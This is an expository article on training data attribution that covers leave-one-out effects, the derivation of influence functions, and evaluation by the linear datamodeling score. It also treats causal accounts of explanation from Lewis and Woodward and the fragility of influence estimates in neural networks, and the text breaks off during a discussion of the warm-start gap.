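# Explaining a model by what it would have done without some of its training data, and when estimates of this are wrong

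## The leave-out question and its first-order estimate

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to its training data by scoring how much each training example mattered to something the model did. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled or maliciously planted examples, to choose data for later models, and to explain why a model gave one answer rather than another. In most of this work, the score represents a counterfactual, namely what the model would have done without that example.

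A model here is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. A small image classifier has a few thousand of them, a large language model billions. The training set is a list of $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, which might be labelled photographs or passages of text. A loss function $L(z, \theta)$ gives a number for how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$, and training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss smallest:

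$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, \theta).$$

The query $q$ is the input or output that needs explaining, and $f(q, \theta)$ is a single number that measures the model's behaviour on it, often the loss on $q$. Retraining means running the whole training procedure again on a changed dataset, rather than adjusting the finished model.

### Leave-out effects

Write $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters that come out of retraining without example $z_i$. The leave-one-out effect of $z_i$ on the query is

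$$\Delta_i(q) = f(q, \hat\theta_{-i}) - f(q, \hat\theta).$$

If $f$ is the loss, a positive value means that the model does worse on the query without $z_i$, so the example had been helping. For a set $T$ of examples the definition is the same, with the whole set gone at once:

$$\Delta_T(q) = f(q, \hat\theta_{-T}) - f(q, \hat\theta).$$

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, treat this leave-set-out question as the basic task of data attribution.

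Neither formula depends on the kind of model, so the definitions apply to neural networks as well as decision trees. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, also count it as a strength that a layperson can understand them. The drawback is that an exact answer takes one retraining per removal, so scoring every example in a training set of $n$ examples takes $n + 1$ trainings, counting the original. For 55,000 images, that is 55,001 trainings, and scoring all pairs of images takes about 1.5 billion. Models whose training involves random choices may need more, since one run per removal may not separate the effect of the removal from chance.

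For a few models, we can quickly compute the exact effect of leaving out training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a query by looking up the most similar training examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report an exact method that scores all $n$ training examples in roughly $n \log n$ steps. Least-squares regression has a closed formula. Neural networks have neither, so we rely on estimates for them.

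### Deriving the influence function

The influence function is the best known of these estimates. It works out how fast the parameters change when an example's weight in the average changes by a tiny amount, then extrapolates from that rate to a full removal. The idea comes from robust statistics. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) used the first derivative of an estimator to study its sensitivity to small changes. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit.

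Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to modern machine learning, and the derivation below is in substance theirs. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average training loss. Pick an example $z$ and give it extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels $z$'s contribution to the average, so the result is the model retrained without $z$. Values in between correspond to training with reduced weight on $z$.

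At a minimum the gradient, which is the vector of first derivatives, equals zero. Therefore

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so both sides have the same derivative with respect to $\epsilon$:

$$\left[\nabla^2 R + \epsilon\, \nabla^2 L\right] \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

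Now set $\epsilon = 0$ and write $H$ for $\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$. This is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying through by its inverse gives the response of the parameters:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The chain rule carries the response over to the query. The rate at which $f(q, \hat\theta(\epsilon))$ changes is the gradient of $f$ times the rate at which the parameters change. Multiplying that rate by $-1/n$, the weight change that amounts to removal, yields the estimate:

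$$\Delta_i(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

The gradient on the right is the pull of example $z_i$ on the parameters, which is large for examples the model fits badly. The gradient on the left is the sensitivity of the query to the parameters. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for how tightly the other examples constrain the parameters, so a pull moves the parameters a long way in directions where that constraint is weak. Koh and Liang show why the inverse Hessian matters with a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 is estimated to help the model recognise a given test image of a 7, but with it, many of those images are estimated to be harmful. The model treats these images as very different from the test image, so training on them makes it less likely to classify the test image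 as a 7.

The usual estimate for a set of examples is the sum of the estimates for the individual examples. This makes it easy to search for influential groups, since the set of a given size with the largest predicted effect consists of the examples with the largest individual estimates.

The formula is hard to compute for large models. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, which for a billion parameters is $10^{18}$, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix by approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ with the query's gradient, using an iterative procedure that only needs products of the Hessian with a vector. Each of those products takes about as much computation as a gradient. They run this procedure once per query, after which each training example requires one gradient and one dot product.

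The derivation also makes several assumptions about the training problem. Writing $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ as a function assumes that the loss has a unique minimum. If it has several, a fresh run may reach a different one from the original, so changing an example's weight doesn't determine a single set of new parameters. The derivation rules this out by assuming strict convexity, which means that the loss surface is a single bowl curving upward in every direction, and it also assumes that the Hessian is invertible. Setting the gradient to zero assumes full convergence, because the gradient is generally not zero when training stops early. The loss must also have second derivatives. Finally, multiplying the rate at $\epsilon = 0$ by $-1/n$ assumes that removing an example is a small enough change for the rate to stay roughly constant.

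Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions. A neural network's loss typically has many minima, and training often stops before reaching one. The Hessian of the loss may also have no inverse, and the usual fix is damping, which adds a constant to its diagonal.

### Fitting a mean to four numbers

The estimate can be wrong even when the minimum is unique and training reaches it. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, the training set is 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each example $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2, so the exact leave-one-out effect on the fit is $-2$.

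For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on 10 is $-(10 - 4) = -6$ and the Hessian is 1, so the parameter changes by $+6$ per unit of weight. A weight change of $-1/4$ therefore gives a parameter change of $-6/4 = -1.5$, and the predicted fit is 2.5. The estimate has the right sign but is only three quarters of the actual change.

In so small a case the missing quarter is easy to locate. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 10, the exact minimum is

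$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \frac{4 + 10\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon} = 4 + \frac{6\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}.$$

The influence function keeps the $6\epsilon$ and drops the denominator, which is the curvature of the weighted loss. As the weight of the 10 shrinks, the curvature falls, so the remaining numbers move the fit more easily than the original Hessian implies. At $\epsilon = -1/4$, the curvature is 3/4 of its original value.

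Statisticians have a name for the quantity that repairs this. In least squares, the leverage of a data point is how far the fitted value at that point moves when the point itself moves by one unit. Raise the 10 to 11 and the mean goes from 4 to 4.25, so the leverage is 1/4. Dividing the estimated change by 1 minus the leverage gives $-1.5 / 0.75 = -2$, the true effect. The correction is exact for all four numbers:

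| Number removed | Fit after retraining | True change | Influence estimate | Estimate divided by 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.50 | −2 |

Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all $n$ training examples add up to the number of parameters, $p$. The average is therefore $p/n$, which roughly indicates when the correction matters in a least-squares fit. A typical estimate falls short by a tenth of a percent when there are a thousand examples per parameter, and by half when there are two. Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the same division to logistic regression, where the leverage of example $i$ becomes $\hat y_i(1 - \hat y_i)\, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$, with $x_i$ the input, $\hat y_i$ the predicted probability, and $H$ the Hessian of the summed loss rather than the average.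 Outside least squares the correction is no longer exact, because the curvature changes with the parameters.

Estimating the change in the query from the change in the parameters can add another error. Suppose the query is the loss on a new number, 5. This loss is 0.5 at the original fit and 4.5 after retraining without the 10, a rise of 4. The influence estimate of the rise is 1.5. Even with the leverage correction it is only 2, because the loss on the query is also curved, and the estimate approximates it with a straight line tangent to it at the original fit.

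### The comparison with retraining on MNIST

Koh and Liang provided the early evidence that influence functions work by checking them against actual retraining. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and estimated the influence of every training image on its loss. For the 500 training images with the largest estimates, positive or negative, they retrained the model without each one in turn and compared the change in test loss with the prediction. The predictions closely matched the actual changes. They also matched when Koh and Liang replaced the near-exact Hessian calculation with a random approximation that drew only 50,000 samples, fewer than the number of training images.

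This is a strong result in a favourable case, where the penalised loss has one minimum, the optimiser reaches it, and there are about seven images for each parameter. The selection of images limits the result somewhat, because an image with a large real effect but a small predicted one would not have been among the 500.

Two further tests in the same work covered cases where the assumptions don't hold. One used a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a kink and so has no second derivative there. The influence estimates were far too large, but when Koh and Liang computed them on a slightly smoothed version of the loss, their correlation with the true changes was 0.95.

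The other test used a small convolutional network, trained on a tenth of MNIST, that had not converged after 500,000 steps. With damping, the estimates for the 100 most influential images correlated with the actual changes at 0.86. That figure encouraged people to apply the method to neural networks. But Koh and Liang measured the actual changes by removing an image and continuing training from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps, not by retraining as defined above. Later comparisons with retraining from scratch found much weaker agreement. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found good agreement for logistic regression and poor agreement for neural networks.

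### Rank correlation and the linear datamodeling score

Removing examples one at a time is a slow way to test an attribution method, and in a large training set most single removals change very little. The standard test now uses random subsets. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it as the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, building on earlier work that predicted a model's outputs from the list of examples in its training set. The procedure for one query is as follows:

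1. Draw $m$ random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Retrain a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. For each subset, predict the output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples it contains.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs.

The LDS of a method is the average of this correlation over many queries. The scores in step 3 must measure the effect of including an example, so a leave-one-out estimate, which measures the effect of removing it, is used with its sign reversed. Park and colleagues give the number of retrained models as 100 to 500.

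Rank correlation, here Spearman's version, measures whether two lists put the same items in the same order. Replace each value by its rank within its own list, then take the ordinary correlation of the ranks. When there are no ties this equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $j$. It is 1 for identical orders and $-1$ for opposite ones. With three items, swapping two neighbours brings it down to 0.5.

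This measure ignores the size of the predicted changes, as the four numbers from before show. If we retrain on three of the possible pairs, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 10}, the true fits are 1.5, 2 and 6. Adding the influence estimates for the missing numbers to the original fit of 4 gives predictions of 2.75, 3 and 5. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, as it would be if we tested all six pairs. Yet every predicted change is half the true one: $-1.25$ instead of $-2.5$, $-1$ instead of $-2$, and $+1$ instead of $+2$. Multiplying the scores by a thousand would not alter the correlation either. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that any strictly increasing transformation leaves a rank correlation unchanged, so it does not test whether the predicted changes have the right magnitude. That may not matter for choosing which documents to inspect,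 but it matters a great deal for a claim such as "without these documents the model would have refused", which depends on how large the change is.

An LDS also depends on how it was measured. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) points out that its target is a retrained model's expected output, averaged over the randomness of training, but evaluators have only a handful of runs per subset. If the variance from randomness is $\lambda$ times the variance from the choice of subset, and evaluators average $R$ runs, the ordinary correlation is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$. The paper estimates $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset. A flawless attribution method would then score only about three quarters with five runs per subset, and under a half with one. The two language models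 tested were much less noisy, with $\lambda$ at 0.19 and 0.39. An LDS of 0.4 can therefore mean a mediocre method or a noisy test, and scores from different set-ups are hard to compare.

The size of the subsets also matters. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove a random 1% of the data at a time, a much milder change than keeping only half.

### What a faithful explanation has to get right

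An explanation of a model's behaviour by its training data is faithful when it correctly describes how that particular model's behaviour depended on the data. An estimate can fail to be faithful because it is an inaccurate answer to the right question, as 2.5 was for the mean, or because it is an accurate answer to a different question. These two failures are easy to confuse.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate the question from its estimate by requiring every attribution score to specify the behaviour it concerns, the hypothetical change to the data, and the training process that turns that change into a different model. In one experiment, they used a logistic regression model with a single optimum, which let them compute precise reference values, and varied one part of the specification at a time. Removing an example and increasing its weight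 led to different rankings of the training set. When they varied the training process, the ranking from a single gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the one from the inverse-Hessian response. Approximation error cannot explain these disagreements, so a better solver would not remove them.

For neural networks, the dispute is mainly about the training process. Three counterfactuals compete:

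- **A nudge to the finished model.** Take the trained parameters, reduce the weight of the example, and let the model shift slightly while staying close to where it is. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions on neural networks approximate a precise version of this, the proximal Bregman response function.
- **The average over new training runs.** Train many models from scratch without the example, with fresh random choices each time, and compare their average behaviour with that of models trained on the full data. This is the counterfactual behind the LDS.
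- **The same run repeated without the data.** Keep the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice of the original run, and leave out only the example. Ilyas and Engstrom pursue this version by differentiating through the steps of training, a technique known as unrolled differentiation.

For the mean of four numbers, the choice hardly matters. Minimising the loss without the 10 gives 2 whether we start from the finished fit, a random number, or the original run's starting point. But a trained neural network depends on its starting point and the order of its training data, so the three procedures can give different answers for the same example and query.

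## Why leaving data out appeals as a causal explanation

Under any of these procedures, the explanation is that the model would have behaved differently without certain examples. The case for explaining models this way starts from the source of their behaviour, since Hammoudeh and Lowd write that all model decisions are rooted in the training data. They want to know which training examples caused a particular prediction. On this view, someone who asks why a model does something should look for the data that made the difference, and the way to check whether data made a difference is to remove it. Two influential philosophical accounts of causation support this reasoning, and model training fits both unusually well.

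### Lewis and Woodward on causes

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that a cause is something that makes a difference to what happens. In his theory, an event $e$ causally depends on a separate event $c$ if $e$ would not have occurred had $c$ not occurred (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). Lewis tests this by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. The event $e$ depends on $c$ if some world with neither event is more similar to the actual world than any world with $e$ but not $c$.

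The most similar worlds usually share the actual past until just before $c$, depart from it through one small change, and then follow the actual laws of nature. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who cracks an egg at 8:00, fries it and eats it. To work out what would have happened if she hadn't cracked it, we keep everything up to 8:00, prevent the cracking, and let events run on, and she doesn't eat the egg. A world in which the egg ends up in the pan anyway is much less similar to ours, because it needs further changes to account for the egg in the pan, the empty shell in the bin and her memory of cracking it.

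A training run can be treated in the same way. Suppose an example first appears at step 400 of a 1,000-step run. We keep the starting parameters, the data order and the first 399 steps, leave the example out from step 400 onwards, and apply the same update rule until the run ends. Lewis's rule about the past also excludes inferring backwards from an event to its causes, so the leave-out question is about a dataset that lacks only that example. Without the rule, we might reason that if a news article had been missing from the dataset, the program collecting web pages had probably failed that day, and hundreds of other articles would have been missing too.

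Lewis later extended the theory to causes that only change probabilities. In that version, $e$ depends on $c$ if the chance of $e$ would have been much lower without $c$. This suits language models, which usually sample their words from a probability distribution. If removing some documents lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.2, those documents helped cause the refusal the model gave, even though it might have refused without them.

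In James Woodward's manipulation-based account of causation, $X$ causes $Y$, roughly, if changing $X$ in the right way would change $Y$. Woodward calls the right kind of change an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for it. In training, $X$ is whether an example is in the dataset and $Y$ is the model's behaviour on the query.

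| Condition on the intervention | What it requires when leaving out an example |
|---|---|
| It alone determines the value of $X$ | The researcher decides whether the example is in the dataset |
| It affects $Y$ only through $X$ | Deleting the example changes nothing else about training |
| It has no cause that also affects $Y$ by another route | The reason for deleting the example does not also change how the model is trained |
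| It leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were | The remaining data, the architecture and the settings stay the same |

The second condition is easy to break. The encyclopedia gives the example of an inert drug that helps patients only through the placebo effect of receiving it. Giving the drug changes how many recover, but the drug itself isn't the cause. Deleting a training example can have a similar side effect. Many programs shuffle the dataset with a random number generator, and shuffling 999 examples generally gives a completely different order from shuffling 1,000, even with the same seed. Deleting one example and rerunning the program therefore changes the order of all the others, which may account for part of the measured difference. One remedy is to leave the example in its place in the order but give it zero weight in the loss.

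The third condition is why comparing existing models isn't enough. Models trained on medical textbooks might give better medical answers because the companies that buy textbooks also spend more on training. Adding or removing the textbooks while holding everything else fixed separates the effect of the textbooks from the effect of the spending.

Woodward defines the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ as the difference between the values $Y$ takes under two settings of $X$, with background circumstances fixed. When $X$ is whether the training set includes some data, this difference is the leave-out effect. When $Y$ is partly random, the definition uses expected values, as Li and colleagues do when they define influence.

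The two accounts are closely related. Woodward (2007) points out that specifying what counts as an intervention plays the same role as Lewis's measure of similarity between worlds. So for a trained model, a written retraining procedure can replace a judgement about which world is most similar to ours. Someone still has to choose the procedure, and the philosophy doesn't settle which one. Lewis's rule about the past favours keeping the original run's random choices, while a definition in terms of expected values fits an average over new runs.

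### A counterfactual that researchers can run

Philosophers who wanted to ground knowledge in experience long distrusted counterfactuals because such claims refer to possibilities that never happened. A historian who claims that a war would not have broken out without a particular assassination cannot replay the year without it to check. Medicine can test such claims, but only for groups, because a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. A clinical trial instead compares patients who received the drug with others who didn't. This shows the average effect, but the effect on any one patient remains an inference.

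With a model, anyone who has the dataset, the training program and enough computing power to retrain can observe what happens both with and without the data. So a claim such as "without these fifty documents the model would have refused" can be tested, and it is false if models retrained without the documents comply as often as the original did. The training program also specifies every update to the parameters, so the mechanism between cause and effect is known in a way that it seldom is for a drug and a recovery.

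Because training is random, estimating one leave-one-out effect requires training models repeatedly. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many. They also observe that few organisations outside industry can afford to train some of the leading models even once.

Researchers could run the test on the largest models but rarely do, and often use smaller models instead. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price used a similar substitution to defend causal claims about things nobody can manipulate. They argued that we can say friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake because seismologists can manipulate artificial simulations of the plates. The encyclopedia's objection is that a small-scale model may omit processes that become important at full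 size. The same objection applies when researchers retrain a small language model to explain a large one. The advantage over history and medicine is therefore greatest for models that someone can afford to retrain.

### Contrasts, readable evidence and something to do

People who ask for an explanation often have an alternative in mind. They want to know why a loan application was refused rather than approved, or why the model called an animal a cat rather than a dog. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis distinguishes these contrastive why-questions from plain ones. The leave-out effect contrasts two datasets, and a suitable choice of $f$ can also contrast outputs.

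The second contrast can change which examples matter. Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for fox and 0.1 for dog. Retrained without a certain training image, it gives 0.6 for cat, 0.1 for fox and 0.3 for dog. The image had no effect on the probability of cat, so it does not help answer "why cat?" But it matters a good deal to "why cat rather than dog?", because cat was six times as probable as dog with the image and only twice as probable without it.

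In a logistic regression experiment, Li and colleagues ranked training examples by their exact effect on several measures of the same prediction. Ranking by the loss gave the same order as ranking by a soft margin, which compares the correct class with all the others together. Ranking by a hard margin, which compares the correct class with only the highest-scoring incorrect class, gave a significantly different order. An explanation that is accurate for one comparison can therefore be misleading for another.

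Training examples are also easier to understand than parameters. A reader can learn nothing from a list of a billion numbers, but may see at once what went wrong when shown a photograph with the wrong label. The reader may also see how to fix it, for example by deleting the photograph, correcting the label or collecting more photographs like it. The leave-out question appeals to engineers for this reason, because if a leave-out claim is true, deleting the data and retraining will change the behaviour.

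### What developers said they wanted

There is little research on whether people want explanations of this kind. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues began by interviewing ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care, human resources and autonomous vehicles. None had heard of training data attribution. Those who only used a finished system had little interest in its training data, or no time to look into it. The developers were much more interested, because they already spent most of their effort on data and often traced faults to it.

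Nguyen and colleagues then surveyed 31 people with experience of developing models. Each worked through two imaginary debugging tasks, one for a bird-identification app and one for a credit-scoring app. They saw a mistake by a real model and chose which information about the training data would best help them understand the mistake. They could rank training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight, and could ask to see between one and ten examples.

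The standard leave-one-out score, which measures the effect of removing a single example, was a poor match for what participants wanted. Nobody asked to see only one example, and 64% of the choices were for ten, the most on offer. Participants said that a group gave them a better overview and let them check their own theory of the mistake. Removal accounted for 38% of the choices, extra weight for 39% and changed labels for 23%, differences too small to show a general preference. Participants tended to choose according to their theory. Someone who thought the training images lacked variety wanted to add new ones, which a list of existing examples to remove cannot identify.

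Some answers do support the causal approach. One participant wrote that removing the examples would show whether they had been confusing the model. Others wanted to know how a change would affect the whole model, since a deletion that fixes one mistake may cause others. The survey was small, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, and used a mock interface. It recorded preferences and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone fix a model. Even so, it suggests that developers' questions are usually about a set of examples, and often about adding or correcting data.

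### Texts that support an answer and texts that caused it

Some systems attribute an answer to sources without claiming that the sources caused it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls an attribution corroborative if the source supports what the model said, and contributive if the source was in the training data and helped to produce the answer. A corroborative source can be a page the model never saw, and it would support the same answer from any other model. Whether a source is contributive depends on the particular model, because the test is what that model would have done without it.

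Worledge and colleagues use the running example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer. Whether the page contributed to the answer depends on what happens when the model is retrained without it. They describe two ways to measure this, by the change in the loss on the original answer or by whether the answer's meaning changes. If the retrained model says "3,475,000 meters", the loss on the original wording may change a lot, but the page did not contribute by the second measure, because the new answer states the same fact. If it says "At least 3,000 kilometers", the page did contribute by that measure, because the answer no longer gives the exact figure.

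The training example most similar to an output can have no effect on it. If we add a 4 to the four numbers used earlier, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best fit is still the mean, 4, and one training example now matches the output exactly. Removing that example doesn't change the mean, but removing the 10, the number furthest from the output, lowers it to 2.5. In this model, the effect of removing an example is proportional to its distance from the fit, so ranking the five numbers by similarity reverses their ranking by effect. Similarly, if thousands of other pages give the same diameter as the astronomy page, a model trained without that page would probably still give that diameter, because the pages are redundant causes.

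Language models don't work like a mean, and a training text similar to an output will often have affected it. But similarity alone cannot establish that effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that finds the training texts its model represents most similarly to an output, and explicitly makes no claim that those texts influenced the output.

Li and colleagues show what causal meaning a similarity score can have. Suppose the last layer of a model computes $f_w(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed list of features of the input and $w$ is a list of adjustable weights. Take one training step of size $\eta$ that raises the output on a training example $x_k$. The weights become $w + \eta\,\phi(x_k)$, and the output on the query changes by

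$$\eta\,\phi(q)^\top \phi(x_k).$$

Apart from the constant $\eta$, this is the similarity between the features of the query and those of the example. So the score is exactly right for a small step in the direction of $x_k$. But that step ignores the example's label and how well the model already fits it, and it doesn't remove the example from the training data.

The best kind of attribution depends on the purpose. A lawyer checking a generated document needs sources that support it, whether or not the model was trained on them. If a developer wants to stop a model from repeating a falsehood, they need to find the training texts it learned the falsehood from. Worledge and colleagues argue that some tasks need both kinds. For example, to show that a model memorised a passage, one might look for a training text that matches the output and had a large effect on it.

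### Whether a dependence gives the reason

The most natural objection is that an output can depend on a training example without the example revealing why the model produced that output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that could recognise cars by their bodies or by the highways behind them. If most of the cars in the training set are on highways, ordinary training doesn't prevent the model from relying on the background. Suppose that removing one photograph of a car on a highway lowers the model's confidence on a similar query from 0.9 to 0.7. The drop shows that the output depends on the photograph, but not whether the model learned from the car or the road. This matters because a model that relies on roads will fail on a car in a field. The effect of leaving out an example also doesn't show what calculation inside the model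 produced the answer.

One reply is that explanations don't have to be complete. Lewis held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, and the history of a model's output includes its training as well as the calculation that produced the output. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) similarly contrasts explanations based on data with attempts to understand a model's internal workings. Each approach provides information that the other leaves out. For example, an engineer who finds the part of a network that detects highways still doesn't know which training images caused it to develop.

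A second reply is that researchers can change part of an example and keep the rest. They could replace the highway in the training photograph with a field and retrain. If confidence again falls to 0.7, and painting out the car while keeping the road leaves it at 0.9, the road was what mattered. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists work that attributes behaviour to single words or word fragments and to broader concepts. Researchers can also test what the finished model relies on, with less computation, by changing the background of the query without retraining. This can show that the model uses the road, and the retraining test shows where it learned to.

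These replies answer the complaint about cars and roads better than the one about the model's internal workings. No edit to the training data, however fine-grained, shows how the model computes an output from a query, so a leave-out effect can't fully explain why the model gave its answer.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a counterfactual is true with whether it is a good explanation. On Woodward's account, a gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of its death, because watering would have saved it. So is the failure of every neighbour who could have watered it, but we would normally mention only the gardener. Similarly, a language model trained without any English text would not have given its answer about the moon in English. Retraining would confirm this, but the same applies to every other English answer the model gives, so it doesn't help explain why the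 model gave this figure rather than another. It may also be true that removing a single document would change the loss from 0.310 to 0.309, but that explains almost nothing about the answer.

Retraining can establish whether the counterfactual is true, but whether it explains anything depends on what the person asked, including the alternative they had in mind, how large a difference they care about and what they can change. An explanation can also be convincing but false. For example, a training document that states a model's error word for word seems to explain the error, and a developer would know exactly what to delete. If the model still makes the error after retraining without that document, the explanation was wrong.

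## The view that influence functions answer a different question

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) is the best-known evidence that influence estimates disagree with retraining in neural networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested the method on networks of increasing size and found that its estimates were often wrong for deep ones. Two years later, Bae and colleagues interpreted the same failure differently, arguing that influence functions are accurate for neural networks but answer a different question from the leave-one-out one.

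### The fragility results

Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers. Their networks were small enough for them to compute and invert the Hessian exactly, so approximating the inverse could not explain any failure. They took the test flower with the highest loss, removed influential training examples one at a time, and compared the changes in loss with the estimates. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, they also had to add damping to make the Hessian invertible. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

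They then tested image classifiers, where the results were more mixed. On MNIST, with weight decay and the highest-loss test image, the ordinary correlation was 0.95 for a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters, 0.83 for the somewhat larger LeNet and 0.24 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. But on CIFAR-10 several deep networks reached 0.6 or more, and three of them did better without weight decay. In the smallest network, rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Agreement also fell when they removed training images with middling estimates instead of the highest ones. Koh and Liang could not have seen this because they checked the top-ranked images.

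The largest test used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For each of two test images, Basu and colleagues removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time, and the correlations between the estimated and measured effects were below 0.15. But the measured effects were themselves doubtful. When they trained the model for two more passes through the data with nothing removed, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

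Extra training could interfere in this way because Basu and colleagues, like Koh and Liang, mostly continued training from the finished parameters instead of retraining from scratch. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, they continued for about 6% of the original number of steps. A check that included retraining from scratch gave similar correlations. Still, most of their evidence shows influence functions failing to predict the effect of a short period of further training, which ought to be easier than predicting the effect of retraining from scratch.

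Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth, so the decline that Basu and colleagues saw on Iris may have been due to chance. The correlations remained low on larger networks. Of the networks they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected one gave a significant correlation.

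Epifano and colleagues argue that the test is at fault. They show two sets of estimates that both have a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true changes, although one set matches the changes apart from scale and the other is far off. They also tracked the test loss while training continued without an example. It settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST model had left the minimum where the influence function was computed. They conclude that there is no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate or unfaithful. This conclusion is too generous, because a faulty test also gives no evidence that the estimates are right.

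### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

Bae and colleagues built a chain of training problems to find where the disagreement comes from. The chain starts with leave-one-out retraining, changes one thing at a time, and ends with the influence estimate. The difference between the solutions of two neighbouring problems measures how much that change contributes to the disagreement. They call three of these differences "gaps", because the change replaces one sensible question with another, and they call the other two "errors".

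Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters of the finished model, which may have stopped short of a minimum. As before, $R(\theta)$ is the average training loss, and removing $z_i$ means minimising

$$R(\theta) - \frac{1}{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

**The warm-start gap** comes from where this minimisation begins. Leave-one-out retraining uses a cold start, which begins at the original run's starting parameters. An influence function describes the neighbourhood of the finished model, so it is closer to a warm start, which begins at $\theta^s$. The two starts may lead to different places if there is more than one minimum.

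Retraining without an example can give a different prediction from continuing to train the finished model without it, as a model with two parameters shows. The model predicts $a x_1 + b x_2$, the loss is half the squared error, and training starts at $a = b = 0$. There are two training examples, the input $(1, 0)$ with target 2 and the input $(0, 1)$ with target 3, so training ends at $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. The first example has $x_2 = 0$, so training on it alone never changes $b$. Without the second example, the model therefore predicts 0 for the input $(0, 1)$ if we retrain from zero, but still predicts 3 if we continue from the finished model.

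The influence estimate for this removal is also zero, even though the example is the only reason the model predicts 3. The model fits the example perfectly, so the gradient of its loss is zero. The estimate is right about small changes in weight, because the best value of $b$ is 3 as long as the example has any weight, and $b$ becomes unconstrained only when the example is removed completely.

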